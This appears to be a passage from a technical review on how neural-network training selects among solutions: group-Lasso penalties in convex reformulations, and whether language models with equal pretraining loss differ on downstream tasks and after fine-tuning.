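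### Selection by an explicit penalty

Supporters of convex reformulation can reply that nobody has to rely on an implicit bias. With weight decay, the loss itself ranks the networks that fit the data, and the group-Lasso penalty in the convex program selects a solution with few active neurons. Ergen and Pilanci note that this preference is hard to see in the original problem and show that it depends on the architecture. For some networks with several outputs or convolutions, the penalty is on the sum of a matrix's singular values, which favours low-rank matrices.

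The two accounts also overlap for two-layer ReLU networks. There, the margin problem minimises the total squared size of the weights. The rescaling argument behind the convex program shows that this is equivalent to minimising the program's penalty. But a convex solver reaches the optimum, while the theorem for gradient descent guarantees only a stationary point.

This is a good reply for two-layer networks, because an engineer can inspect and change the penalty. But the penalty doesn't always select the best predictor. For example, the three-layer convex program had high test error on the fertility dataset.

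### Language models with equal loss

Language-model pretraining is different because the model sees most of the text only about once. Each new batch therefore gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss on unseen text. The training loss stays close to the loss on new text from the same sources, and there are no perfect fits to choose among. A lower training loss is then better in itself, and flatness may even conflict with it. *How Does Local Landscape Geometry Evolve in Language Model Pre-Training?* (2026) describes a trade-off in which high noise tends to find wide basins and low noise finds deeper ones.

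But people use language models for more than predicting similar text, so it still matters whether two models with the same loss are equally good at other things. *LLMs on the Line* (2025) suggests that they mostly are. When two training setups reached similar losses on the same pretraining data, their losses on many other tasks were also similar. Of the factors tested, only the choice of data had much effect on this relationship.

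Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Nexus*, reached a different conclusion with models of 130 million to 3 billion parameters. Pretraining data come from many sources, and weights that minimise the total loss can be far from the minimum for each source. They report that standard optimisers such as AdamW often end at such points, and they designed Nexus to bring the minima closer together. With Nexus, their 3-billion-parameter model reached the same pretraining loss, but its loss on unfamiliar data was 0.012 lower and its accuracy on difficult reasoning tasks was up to 15.0 per cent higher. The two papers may be compatible, since a difference of 0.012 is easy to miss when comparing losses, even if it goes with a larger difference in accuracy.

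A lower loss does not always improve performance on tasks either. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) compared two models with 130 million parameters, one trained with Muon and one with AdamW, whose validation losses differed by 0.017. The Muon model did better on four of seven standard tasks and the AdamW model on three, and their average accuracies were 0.3 points apart. Models this small score close to chance on several of the tasks, so the test could easily have missed a real difference.

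Differences can also appear during later training. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that different optimisers leave different patterns in a model's singular values and activations, and that a model forgets less when fine-tuned with the optimiser used in pretraining. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) compares how models that differ only in their pretraining weight decay perform after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Models with lower pretraining loss usually did better. But in three of the five groups, some models with similar losses performed differently after fine-tuning, and in three groups a model with a lower loss did worse than one with a higher loss. Keeping only the run with the lowest pretraining loss can therefore discard the model that would have been best after fine-tuning.
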